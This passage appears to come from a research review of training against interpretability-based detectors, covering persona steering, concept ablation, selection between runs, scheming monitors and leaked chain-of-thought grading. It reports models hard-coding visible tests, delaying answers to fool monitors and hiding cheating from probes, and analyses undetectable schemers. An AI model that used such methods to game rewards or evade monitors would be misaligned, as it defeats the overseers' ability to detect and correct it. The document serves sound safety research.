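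The protection varies widely between traits and models. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0, and on the smaller Qwen3-4B it made almost no difference. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, where the hallucination score stayed at 70% or above on all three models even at the highest strength they tried.

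In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi recommended the method because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang and colleagues confirmed that MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as they varied the steering strength, but found that the model's refusals changed too. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, from 72.3% to 4.4%. Part of this drop was probably a reversal of damage from the hallucination data, which had weakened refusals considerably. With the sycophancy vector on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the large ones show that a vector for one trait can alter behaviour that a developer monitors separately.

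*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventative steering with other defences on four kinds of narrow bad data. Steering with an evil persona vector reduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B by 96.6% on average, and building the vector took less than one GPU-hour. Whether the model still learned the narrow task depended on the data.

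| Training data | Bad answers on the narrow task, no defence | With preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Medical advice | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Legal advice | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Security advice | 16.8% | 6.2% |

The table shows that steering is selective. It suppressed much of the harmful advice, including bad medical advice that few developers would miss, but left the coding flaws alone. This is presumably because advice that harms the reader has more in common with the evil direction than flawed code does. A defence that doesn't use the model's internals did about as well. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of carefully chosen safe examples, misalignment fell by 94.3% and the model still learned all four narrow tasks. This may be one reason why preventative steering had not become common in production training by April 2026, according to *Conditional misalignment*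 (2026).

The sign of the vector matters. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction while training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Random directions of the same size caused no increase. The last row of the two-dimensional example has the same outcome, because fitting the data still requires the trait and the weights must supply more of it to offset the subtraction. Drake and Eberstadt take the result as a warning against removing directions in general. They may be right, but this experiment doesn't show that ablation would backfire, because they subtracted a fixed amount, whereas ablation leaves no push along the direction.

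### Both ideas in reinforcement learning

The only published test of preventative steering in reinforcement learning seems to be a small one by Kaczér and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics problems with GRPO. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. Accuracy stayed at 66% when they added a weak evil vector during training, and fell to 38% with a stronger one. These are averages over three seeds on 100 test problems.

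The same kind of vector did no harm in supervised training on harmless tasks, so the problem probably lies in how reinforcement learning gets its data. The responses in a supervised dataset are fixed, so the vector cannot change them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts. If the vector is active at that point, the attempts come from an altered model, and training improves that model instead of the one the developer will deploy. Asking for the trait in the prompt did not cause the same problem. Accuracy reached 91% with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model to be evil and the developer later drops the instruction.

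*VSPO* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that steers the model while it generates attempts but not during the update. For each prompt, the model writes one attempt at each of several steering strengths, and GRPO trains the unsteered policy towards the attempts with higher rewards. This gives training a wider range of behaviour to reinforce. It does not remove the need for the weights to learn a trait, so it is not a substitute for preventative steering.

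In reinforcement learning, the method most similar to ablation acts on weight updates instead of activations. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of weight change shift much more in runs that learn to cheat than in clean runs. Its method therefore confines each gradient to a set of directions taken from a clean reference. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed cheating and better preserved task performance. A delay is useful if the developer stops training before cheating starts, but it is weaker than prevention.

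### How training rebuilds an ablated concept

Neither method rewards a low detector score or selects among responses, so they apply no selection by the −ln *p* measure. But the gradient still pushes the model to reduce the loss, and if the unwanted concept would help with that, the model can learn to represent it somewhere the ablation doesn't affect.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a small linear model. Suppose a layer receives a useful signal *x*_c and an unwanted signal *x*_u, which are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The layer writes the unwanted signal to the first coordinate and the useful one to the second, so *h* = (*x*_u, *x*_c). The output is the sum of the two coordinates, and the correct answer is *x*_c + *x*_u. If the developer ablates *v* = (1, 0), the output becomes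 *x*_c, which leaves an error of *δ* = −*x*_u.

Let *W*_u be the vector along which the layer writes the unwanted signal, *w* the weights with which the output reads the layer, and *P* the ablation. Gradient descent changes *W*_u at the rate

*dW*_u*/dt = −(Pw) E[δ x*_u*]*

Here *w* = (1, 1), so *Pw* = (0, 1), and the expected product is −1. A step of size 0.1 therefore moves *W*_u from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). The layer now also writes the unwanted signal to the second coordinate, which carries the useful signal. Training continues this way until the output again equals *x*_c + *x*_u, with the ablation still in place.

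Meanwhile, the old copy on the first coordinate and the output weights that read it have received no gradient, so they have not changed. If the developer now removes the ablation, the output becomes *x*_c + 2*x*_u, so the model depends on the unwanted signal twice as heavily as before. This happens only if the model already used the concept before the ablation, since otherwise there would be no old copy to restore.

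Fel and colleagues saw related changes in DINOv2, a vision model that they trained to tell land birds from water birds. In the training images, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so the background predicted the answer as well as the bird did. The researchers erased the background from a middle layer with LEACE, a stronger method related to ablation that removes everything a linear probe could use at that moment. They recomputed the erasure as training went on. At that layer, the original direction's AUROC for detecting the background fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a non-linear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, both linear probes worked again, so the later layers could still use the background.

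A layer can hold information that no linear probe can read. For example, suppose *x*_u and *x*_c are each +1 or −1, and the layer carries their product, *x*_u*x*_c. The product averages zero whether *x*_u is +1 or −1, so a weighted sum of the activations can't separate the two cases. A later layer that also has *x*_c can recover *x*_u by multiplying the product by *x*_c, because *x*_c² = 1.

In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues found that the network learned an approximate product of this kind when they refitted the ablation often. When they refitted it every 20 steps or less often, the concept returned in linear form each time, and a new linear probe explained at least 90% of its variation. When they refitted it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation, while a non-linear probe explained 99%. The network's accuracy was 80%, close to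 the best possible with free use of the concept. They used a single seed.

This result supports Nanda's worry about frequent retraining, which the earlier experiment with a refitted probe in the loss had counted against.

Evidence of rebuilding in language models is less direct. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models with a steering edit built into their weights. Later fine-tuning restored much of the behaviour that the edit had changed but reversed at most 0.79% of the edit itself. The behaviour seems to have returned through a different internal mechanism. If so, a probe along the original direction might no longer detect it.

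Grant and colleagues also tested one of ablation's two effects on its own. They removed the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer but left the activations unchanged. After one epoch of training on evil data, the model scored 89.6 for evil, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. Removing the gradient along a single direction therefore doesn't stop a model from acquiring the trait, though ablation may do better because it also removes the direction from the activations that later layers receive.

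Forcing that component to point away from the trait did reduce the score, to 0.5. Preventative steering has a milder version of this effect. Early in training, it turns a push towards the trait into a push away from it. Including a probe's score in the loss also pushes activations away from the trait. However, the push under steering depends on the data, and it had mostly faded by the end of the run as the weights adjusted.

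### When the wanted solution is easier to learn

Nanda responded to worries about evasion by arguing that an intervention only has to be harder to evade than the desired solution is to learn. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he cites concept ablation fine-tuning, which he worked on, as evidence that this "seems to somewhat work". He expects such techniques to be most effective at shaping how a model generalizes, for example by making it learn a narrow fault instead of a broad one.

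The formula for rebuilding gives his argument a more exact form. The unwanted concept grows in proportion to how strongly the remaining error correlates with it. If the model fits the data in some other way, the error disappears and the rebuilding stops. As a rough model, let the wanted solution remove the remaining error at a rate *k* while rebuilding removes it at a rate *r*. Rebuilding then accounts for a share

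*r / (k + r)*

of the total. If the model learns the wanted solution nine times as fast as it rebuilds the concept, the share is 10%. If there is no wanted solution, *k* is zero and the share is 100%, however slow the rebuilding is. A hard-to-evade intervention only buys time in that case.

Many real tasks fall in between. Suppose the wanted solution can remove only 80% of the error, because the other 20% comes from examples the model can fit only with the unwanted trait. Training may strongly favour the wanted solution at first, but with enough training, all of the remaining error will push the model to rebuild the trait. Insecure code is a favourable case, since a model can write flawed programs without malice. Bad medical advice is less favourable because the harm is a large part of what the model learns from the data.

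The argument is weakest where reinforcement learning rewards lying or cheating and the model can't succeed honestly. Ablating a deception direction doesn't change which answers earn the reward. If a false answer earns more than a true one, training will keep favouring the false answer, along with any internal change that helps produce it. Developers need to fix the reward in such tasks, as they did in the coding environments where they closed the loophole.

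### The detector's own direction or another one

Suppose a developer ablates the direction *w* that a lie detector uses. While the ablation is active, *w · h′* is zero for every text, so the detector gives honest and dishonest answers the same score. Anything that training rebuilds must lie outside *w* to have an effect, and the detector doesn't measure anything there. After the developer removes the ablation, the detector may still respond to whatever the model already had along *w*, but it will miss the rebuilt part.

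If the developer ablates a different direction *v*, the detector keeps the part of *w* orthogonal to *v*. When the cosine between *v* and *w* is 0.5, that part is 87% as long as *w*. The detector's score may then reflect the rebuilt concept.

Steering affects the detector differently, by shifting its readings. In the two-dimensional example, a detector that reads the malice coordinate with a threshold of 1 would flag a text at 1.5. Steering with *α* = 3 leaves the model one unit lower on that coordinate than it started. If every text shifts by that amount, the same text now reads 0.5 and is no longer flagged. The ranking of texts has not changed, so the AUROC would not reveal the problem. The drop of 7.0 units that Grant and colleagues measured suggests that a detector built from the persona vector would need a new threshold. This particular shift would not affect a detector at right angles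 to the steering vector.

Another reason to keep the detector's direction out of training is that a different direction may work better. A logistic probe's weights don't necessarily point in the direction along which the activations change. In the bird task, Fel and colleagues penalized the model for how much its answer depended on the background, and compared two directions for representing the background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, accuracy was about 90% when they penalized the difference in means and about 80% when they penalized a logistic probe's direction. A developer could therefore train with the difference in means and keep the probe for monitoring. However, the two directions would still overlap, and both could fail if the model rebuilt what training removed.

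Choosing a direction far from the detector's is also risky, because it may not control the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt tried several directions on a finished model that gave misaligned answers 21% of the time. Ablating a direction derived from that model's own misaligned answers reduced the rate to about 10%, but ablating an independently built persona vector did not reduce it. A developer can get the more effective kind of direction only by first training a model that misbehaves. Preventative steering also depends on the choice of vector. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, steering with a sycophancy vector left 95% of the evil in place, and steering with a random one left 98%.

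No published study seems to have measured a lie detector's accuracy on a language model after concept ablation fine-tuning or preventative steering. The closest measurement concerns a related method that Fel and colleagues used against sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B. During DPO, they estimated how much the model's preference for one response over another depended on a sycophancy direction *v*:

*ν = (∇s · v)(h · v)*

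Here *s* is the strength of the preference and *∇s* is its gradient with respect to the activation. The loss includes an added term, the square of *ν*. The model still learned most of what it normally would from DPO, without becoming more sycophantic. Preventative steering with the same direction did moderately well, while filtering the data worked no better than training less.

After training with the penalty, the original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe separated the cases perfectly. This is encouraging, but the penalty lets the model keep representing sycophancy as long as its preferences don't depend on it. Ablation prevents the later layers from using the concept at all, so training is more likely to move it elsewhere, and the original detector's AUROC could fall further.

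## Choosing between runs, and testing the detector after training

A developer who keeps a detector out of the loss, the reward and the training data can still weaken it as evidence by using it to choose between models. Suppose a team trains a model, runs the detector on it, gets too many flags, changes a setting and trains again. No single run trains the model to avoid flags, but the team will stop at a run with few flags, whatever the reason for the low count. Picking the checkpoint with the fewest flags or tuning the learning rate until flags fall has the same effect.

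### How strong is selection between runs?

Hochberg notes that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the best score would be about two standard deviations above the average. Choosing one run in 27 applies at most ln 27, or 3.3 nats, of selection, which is small compared with the selection applied by thousands of reinforcement learning updates. Choosing between runs can also keep an evasive model that a run happened to produce, but it cannot create one.

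Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that this makes it a different kind of optimization. In his example, only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. Aligned models pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned ones fail it 90% of the time, but a tiny change to the weights would let any misaligned model pass. Training on the test would probably just make that change, so a model that passed would still have only a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead throws away each failure and tries another idea, Bayes' rule gives

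*P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%*

MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, those who can will mostly be people who know French, but if you advertise a prize for translating it, you will get people who looked up the answer.

The argument holds only if retries are random, but they rarely are. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and look for the best score, and MacDermott accepts that this is a step back towards training. The test also has to pass aligned models much more often than others. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%.

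Training ideas also tend to succeed or fail together. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that each failure should therefore lower a developer's confidence in the remaining ideas. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. A model that passes on the first try has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, its chance is only 19%, because ten failures make it likely that no idea works. The reply recommends using failures to find out which training methods are bad, rather than discarding models one at a time.

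The reply also disputes that training on the test is always worse. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. A training method could make the test useless and still be the better choice if it produced enough aligned models. In MacDermott's example, more than half of all models would have to be aligned for this to happen. Only 18% of his models pass, so cost matters too. A developer who can afford three runs has a 55% chance of getting no passing model, and may then feel obliged to release a failing one.

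### When removing detected schemers raises the risk

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a 2026 forum post, applies similar reasoning to models that scheme, meaning they hide goals their developers did not intend. It divides the models that training might produce into schemers the monitor catches, schemers it never catches, and aligned models. For example, a developer might test several checkpoints, find that the monitor catches 60% of them scheming, and assume that another 10% are schemers it never catches, which leaves 30% aligned.

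If the developer discards every detected schemer and nothing else changes, the remaining probabilities scale up to fill the gap. The chance of an undetectable schemer becomes

*0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25*

and the chance of an aligned model becomes 0.75. A commenter points out that restarting training after each detection does almost exactly this, as long as the runs are independent.

Training against the monitor might do better, if what the model learns carries over to scheming that the monitor can't see. The post measures this with a coefficient *R*, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. Write *A*, *W* and *S* for the starting probabilities of aligned models, detectable schemers and undetectable schemers. After training there are no detectable schemers left, so the chance of an undetectable one is

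*1 / (1 + R·A/S)*

This is no higher than *S* when *R·A/S* is at least (1 − *S*)/*S*. Since 1 − *S* = *A* + *W*, the condition simplifies to

*R ≥ 1 + W/A = 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3*

| *R* | Aligned | Undetectable schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training favours evasion) | 60% | 40% |
| 1 (same as discarding) | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% |

The more checkpoints the monitor catches, the higher *R* needs to be. If it caught only 5% of checkpoints and 85% were aligned, *R* would need to be just 1.06. More examples of bad behaviour should make training more effective, but scheming in many separate checkpoints also means many chances for a detectable schemer to turn into an undetectable one. According to the post, many examples from a single checkpoint would be less worrying.

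MacDermott's example has the same arithmetic but supports the opposite conclusion. Discarding failures raises the chance of an aligned model from 10% to 50%, but also raises the chance of a misaligned model that passes from 9% to 50%. Whether this is better depends on what the developer would have done with the failures. A developer who would never have deployed a detected schemer loses little safety by discarding it, and faces the 25% risk with any model that passes, even the first one trained. The increase from 10% to 25% matters if the developer would otherwise keep the detected schemer under close guard. The post makes an exception for a developer about to hand over control to an AI, since a detectable schemer could then be catastrophic too. In that case, reducing the total chance of scheming from 70% to 25% may justify the higher chance of an undetectable schemer.

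### Objections to the model

One commenter thinks the formula leaves out the main drawback, the loss of an independent check, and doubts that probes are good enough yet to replace it. *R* is also hard to estimate. The post suggests training against some monitors and evaluating with others, but this requires monitors whose failures are uncorrelated. The commenter also expects companies to declare success whether or not they have achieved it, and nobody can easily prove them wrong once the most obvious measurement shows no problem.

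The post's author replied that keeping monitors entirely separate from training may be neither practical nor right. For frequent, individually minor misbehaviour, such as deliberate underperformance, watching the same failure repeatedly has little value, and removing it would let developers rely on the model more for safety research. This is fair for failures that people can measure without the monitor, but less convincing for scheming, where the monitor may provide the only evidence.

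Another commenter questions the fixed categories, arguing that a model probably passes through a detectable stage before becoming an undetectable schemer, and that training against the monitor at that stage could push it further. The commenter would rather have researchers train copies in different environments, read their reasoning and learn which environments produce schemers, without letting any model learn why they withdrew another.

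A third objection is that undetectable schemers are hard to study. Researchers usually test detectors on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but by definition they could not recognize an undetectable schemer. The commenter expects the boundary between detectable and undetectable schemers to be blurred in practice, and thinks researchers would have to work on cases they can only just detect. Nobody has measured *R* for a real model, so the formula is most useful for showing how large an improvement a developer is assuming. In the post's example, a developer who trains anyway is assuming that *R* is at least 3.

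### Four ways to test a trained model

After training, a low flag rate could mean that the model is honest, that its text now fools the probe, or that its activations have moved. Four tests help distinguish between these explanations.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score the new model's text with the original model's activations | Lies hidden by a shift in activations | Text that also fools the probe on the original model |
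| Train a fresh probe on the new model | Whether a new classifier can still read the property | Lies unlike the labelled examples |
| Use a held-out detector | Evasion specific to the training detector | Evasion that transfers, and shared blind spots |
| Check behaviour directly | Failures that the check covers, whatever the activations look like | Rare failures, and good behaviour put on for a test |

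The first test takes little work because it needs no new labels. The developer runs the trained model's responses through both the trained and original models, applies the original probe to each model's activations and compares the scores. Wong and colleagues measured drift this way. A large difference shows that the probe doesn't work on the trained model as it did on the original, but not that training against the probe caused the change. Hochberg examined 18 coding runs with weak KL regularization and no probe penalty, and in all of them the original model's activations gave the higher score, by a median of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test may also fail if the trained model has learned facts that the original didn't know, since the original can't represent a statement as a lie without knowing that it is false.

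Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that after about 360 steps of training with probes on a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B, the same probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. This is reassuring, but the change in the model was modest. The whole system reduced false claims by 58%, but only about 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer of them in the first place. The rest came from corrections inserted into the text and their effect on what the model wrote next.

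A fresh probe needs labelled lies from the new model, which are hard to collect if the model has learned to lie in ways people don't notice. The developer can ask it to lie, but those lies may differ from the ones it learned in training. A high AUROC on a fresh probe shows that the model still represents the property, but doesn't measure how often the model lies. If a linear probe fails, the model may still represent the property in a way that a non-linear probe can detect.

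Keeping a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterward. Hochberg cites an experiment in which models trained against one probe also evaded some probes of other types that weren't used in training. The detector used for the final test must also not be used to choose between runs. If a developer uses it to pick the best of 20 runs, its score on the chosen run will partly reflect that selection. The two-way division of measures that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends therefore needs a third group, so that training, choosing between runs and the final test each use different measures.

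### The same low score from honest and dishonest runs

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show why the behavioural check matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems with hidden tests and one visible test, which the model could pass by hard-coding the expected answer. Before training, their three monitors distinguished cheating from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78.

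Two of the monitors measured how early the model settled on its answer, since a model that copies the expected output doesn't need to reason first. The researchers cut the written reasoning short, had the model answer from there, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Training penalized settling early. In all six runs with these monitors, the median score at the end of training was zero, but the model cheated in 9–16% of responses in three runs and 88–94% in the other three. Runs that differed only in random seed ended up in different groups.

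The cheating models had learned to delay their answers. In one run, all 128 sampled responses began with a promise to read the test cases carefully, and nearly all of those that cheated went on to hard-code the visible test. The hidden tests distinguished the runs immediately.

The third monitor, a linear probe, failed for a simpler reason. The researchers had validated it on activations at the end of the model's code, but during training it read a later token, after an added exchange in which the model was asked if it had been truthful and said yes. The probe's scores there were about one in a billion from the first recorded step, which a developer could have mistaken for perfect success, but all three models learned to cheat in over 95% of responses. Testing the probe on known cheats beforehand, with the same setup as in training, would have exposed the mistake.

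### The divergence test

Hochberg proposes a test for concealment that compares two monitors on the same episodes. One took part in training, while the other is a held-out monitor. Let *κ* be the share of episodes that contain concealed cheating, and let the training monitor and the independent monitor catch such cheating with probabilities *d* and *d′*. If *d′* is larger, the independent monitor should flag more episodes, by a share of

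*(d′ − d)κ*

In Hochberg's example, *d* is 0.1, *d′* is 0.6 and *κ* is 0.3, so the training monitor flags 3% of episodes and the independent monitor flags 18%. If the penalty had removed the cheating, both would flag almost no episodes.

To tell a real difference from chance, the developer looks only at the episodes that exactly one monitor flagged and checks whether the independent monitor flagged significantly more than half of them. An audit of about 50 episodes gives an 80% chance of detecting the concealment in the example. If *d′* were only 0.3, the audit would need about 180 episodes. It would also need more episodes if concealment were rarer. If concealed cheating occurred in 1% of episodes instead of 30%, the developer would need about 1,440 even with the better monitor.

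The calculation assumes that the two monitors catch overt cheating equally often, flag honest work equally often and make independent mistakes. If the independent monitor instead wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes and the training monitor 1%, their flag rates will differ by 4 percentage points even when the model never cheats. In the example, a developer would wrongly conclude from this difference that the model concealed cheating in 8% of episodes.

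Agreement between the monitors proves much less than a difference does. If the model has come to evade the independent monitor too, *d′* equals *d* and the difference disappears while the cheating continues. A model that recognizes the test can also defeat it. Hochberg cites a precedent in which the researcher Charles Ofria ran self-copying computer programs in a separate test and eliminated those that copied too fast. The programs evolved to recognize the test and stop copying during it.

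The hardest assumption to check is that *d′* exceeds *d*, because measuring either requires known examples of concealed cheating. A developer could use cheats from deliberately corrupted models or from earlier incidents, but the current model may conceal its cheating differently. The test works best when the second monitor relies on different evidence, such as hidden tests, rather than another reading of the same activations. A difference would not show that the penalty caused the concealment, since models can conceal cheating without having been trained against a monitor.

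### What low scores meant in 266 training runs

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained four open models to write code while penalizing them with deception probes. The runs covered the two smallest models, three probes, three penalty strengths, five strengths of KL regularization and up to three seeds. The reward depended on a visible test, and other tests were hidden. Hochberg measured the gap between the share of solutions that passed the visible test and the share that passed every test. Hard-coded answers can cause a large gap, but ordinary mistakes also contribute to it.

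He then kept only the runs with a mean probe score of 0.1 or less, as a developer might. A second screen also required a score of 0.1 or less on the original model's activations.

| Runs | Number | Gap above 10 points | Gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 266 | 150 (56%) | 90 (34%) |
| Low score on trained model | 119 | 75 (63%) | 47 (39%) |
| Low score on both models | 67 | 33 (49%) | 19 (28%) |

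The runs that passed the first screen were slightly worse than the full set, so a developer would have done better choosing at random from the full set. The frozen-model check removed 52 of them, including 42 with gaps above 10 points, but nearly half of the remaining runs still failed on behaviour. Some runs with small gaps also produced poor models, because a model that also fails the visible test has no gap. Among the 67 runs that passed both screens, the share of solutions passing every test ranged from 0.5% to 65%.

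The fixed threshold caused part of the trouble. The 54 runs with the strongest KL regularization all had gaps below 10 points, but 36 of them scored above 0.1 and failed the screen. Hochberg then set a separate threshold for each model and probe, using the highest scores among these 54 runs, and applied these thresholds to the other 212 runs. The first screen now kept 168 runs, of which 44% had gaps above 30 points. Adding the frozen-model check left 100 runs and cut that share to 21%. This makes frozen scoring look considerably more useful, though Hochberg chose the thresholds after seeing the results.

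In the reanalysis, Hochberg also compared pairs of runs that differed only in seed and whose probe scores differed by at least 0.01. The run with the lower score passed all the tests less often, by at least five points, in 46 of the 138 pairs, and more often by that much in 23. Restarting with a new seed and keeping the run with the lower score would therefore have hurt more often than it helped. These probes had been part of training, however, so a detector kept out of training might be a better guide.

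Large gaps were less common in runs with stronger probe penalties, so the results don't support a simple case against penalties. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty (72%), 53% of runs at the weakest penalty, 34% at the middle one and 14% at the strongest. KL regularization mattered even more among the runs that passed both screens. All 33 with gaps above 10 points had weak regularization, and none of the 27 with strong regularization had a gap that large. Penalizing the probe score often improved behaviour in these runs, but it also made a low score poor evidence of improvement.

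### Retraining the detector while the model trains

If activations drift during training, developers can refit the probe as training goes on. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda opposes this for probes that influence training, because it may produce a model that no probe can read. A commenter replied that this argument is incomplete. In the commenter's view, adding a probe to the loss can lead to the desired behaviour, to a shift in activations that a new probe can read, or to a shift that no probe can read. If a new probe works after the first shift, the commenter sees no reason to expect the next shift to be worse, and concludes that developers who accepted the risk once should accept it again.

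Nanda answered that repeated refitting "will eventually break your ability to probe", because it puts much more pressure on whether the activations can be read at all. The two positions are compatible, since a risk that is the same for each refit still accumulates. If each refit has a 2% chance of permanently losing readability, the chance of losing it within 50 refits is 64%. The commenter also suggested that constantly updating the probe might make training less likely to shift the model's activations in the first place, which would lower the risk of each refit.

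The experiments described earlier gave conflicting results. Three language models remained readable after short runs in which researchers refitted the probe at every update, but linear probes could no longer detect a concept in a small artificial network when researchers refitted the ablation often enough. Neither experiment tested long reinforcement learning runs, where the total risk would be highest.

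Refitting also requires fresh labels. If the people or models doing the labeling miss a new kind of lie, the refitted probe will learn to score that lie as honest. The risks are much smaller when the refitted probe is used only for monitoring, because its scores put no pressure on the model. A developer can keep one probe frozen to compare results over time and refit another to keep it accurate, as long as neither affects training or the choice of run.

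### When a signal leaks into the reward by accident

A rule that keeps a detector out of training works only if the training system implements it. OpenAI discovered the accidental grading described earlier only when a new automated scan of past runs found it in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The graders were language models that read transcripts and helped set the reward. Their transcripts included the reasoning, although nobody had decided to reward clean reasoning.

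According to Redwood Research's review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no clear effect on the graders' scores and that a general measure of monitorability stayed steady. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no difference on that measure. The reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence but thought it could not rule out a small effect. Graders with slightly different prompts sometimes disagree, which would hide a change in 1% of scores.

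A small effect can still add up in a large run. The reviewer's hypothetical model would make a dangerous statement in one of every thousand affected trajectories, or about 15 per million trajectories overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Frontier training runs are so large that even this fraction of one might involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the subject. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed such statements.

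Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic similar to OpenAI's. It exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a separate, smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after that first discovery.

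Probe scores could leak in similar ways. A monitoring system might write its flags into a log that a grader later reads, or an engineer might use them to clean a dataset without knowing that the probe was meant for the final test. The review also mentions a slower route, in which fine-tuning a new model on an older one's outputs passes on habits that the older model learned under a leaked signal. Automated scans like OpenAI's can catch leaks into a grader's log if they check everything that each grader receives. For the other leaks, developers would need a record of every use of the held-out detector, including every comparison between models. An auditor could at least use that record to put an upper bound on the possible damage from selection. If the team used the detector once to choose among 20 finished models, that choice applied at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of selection pressure.
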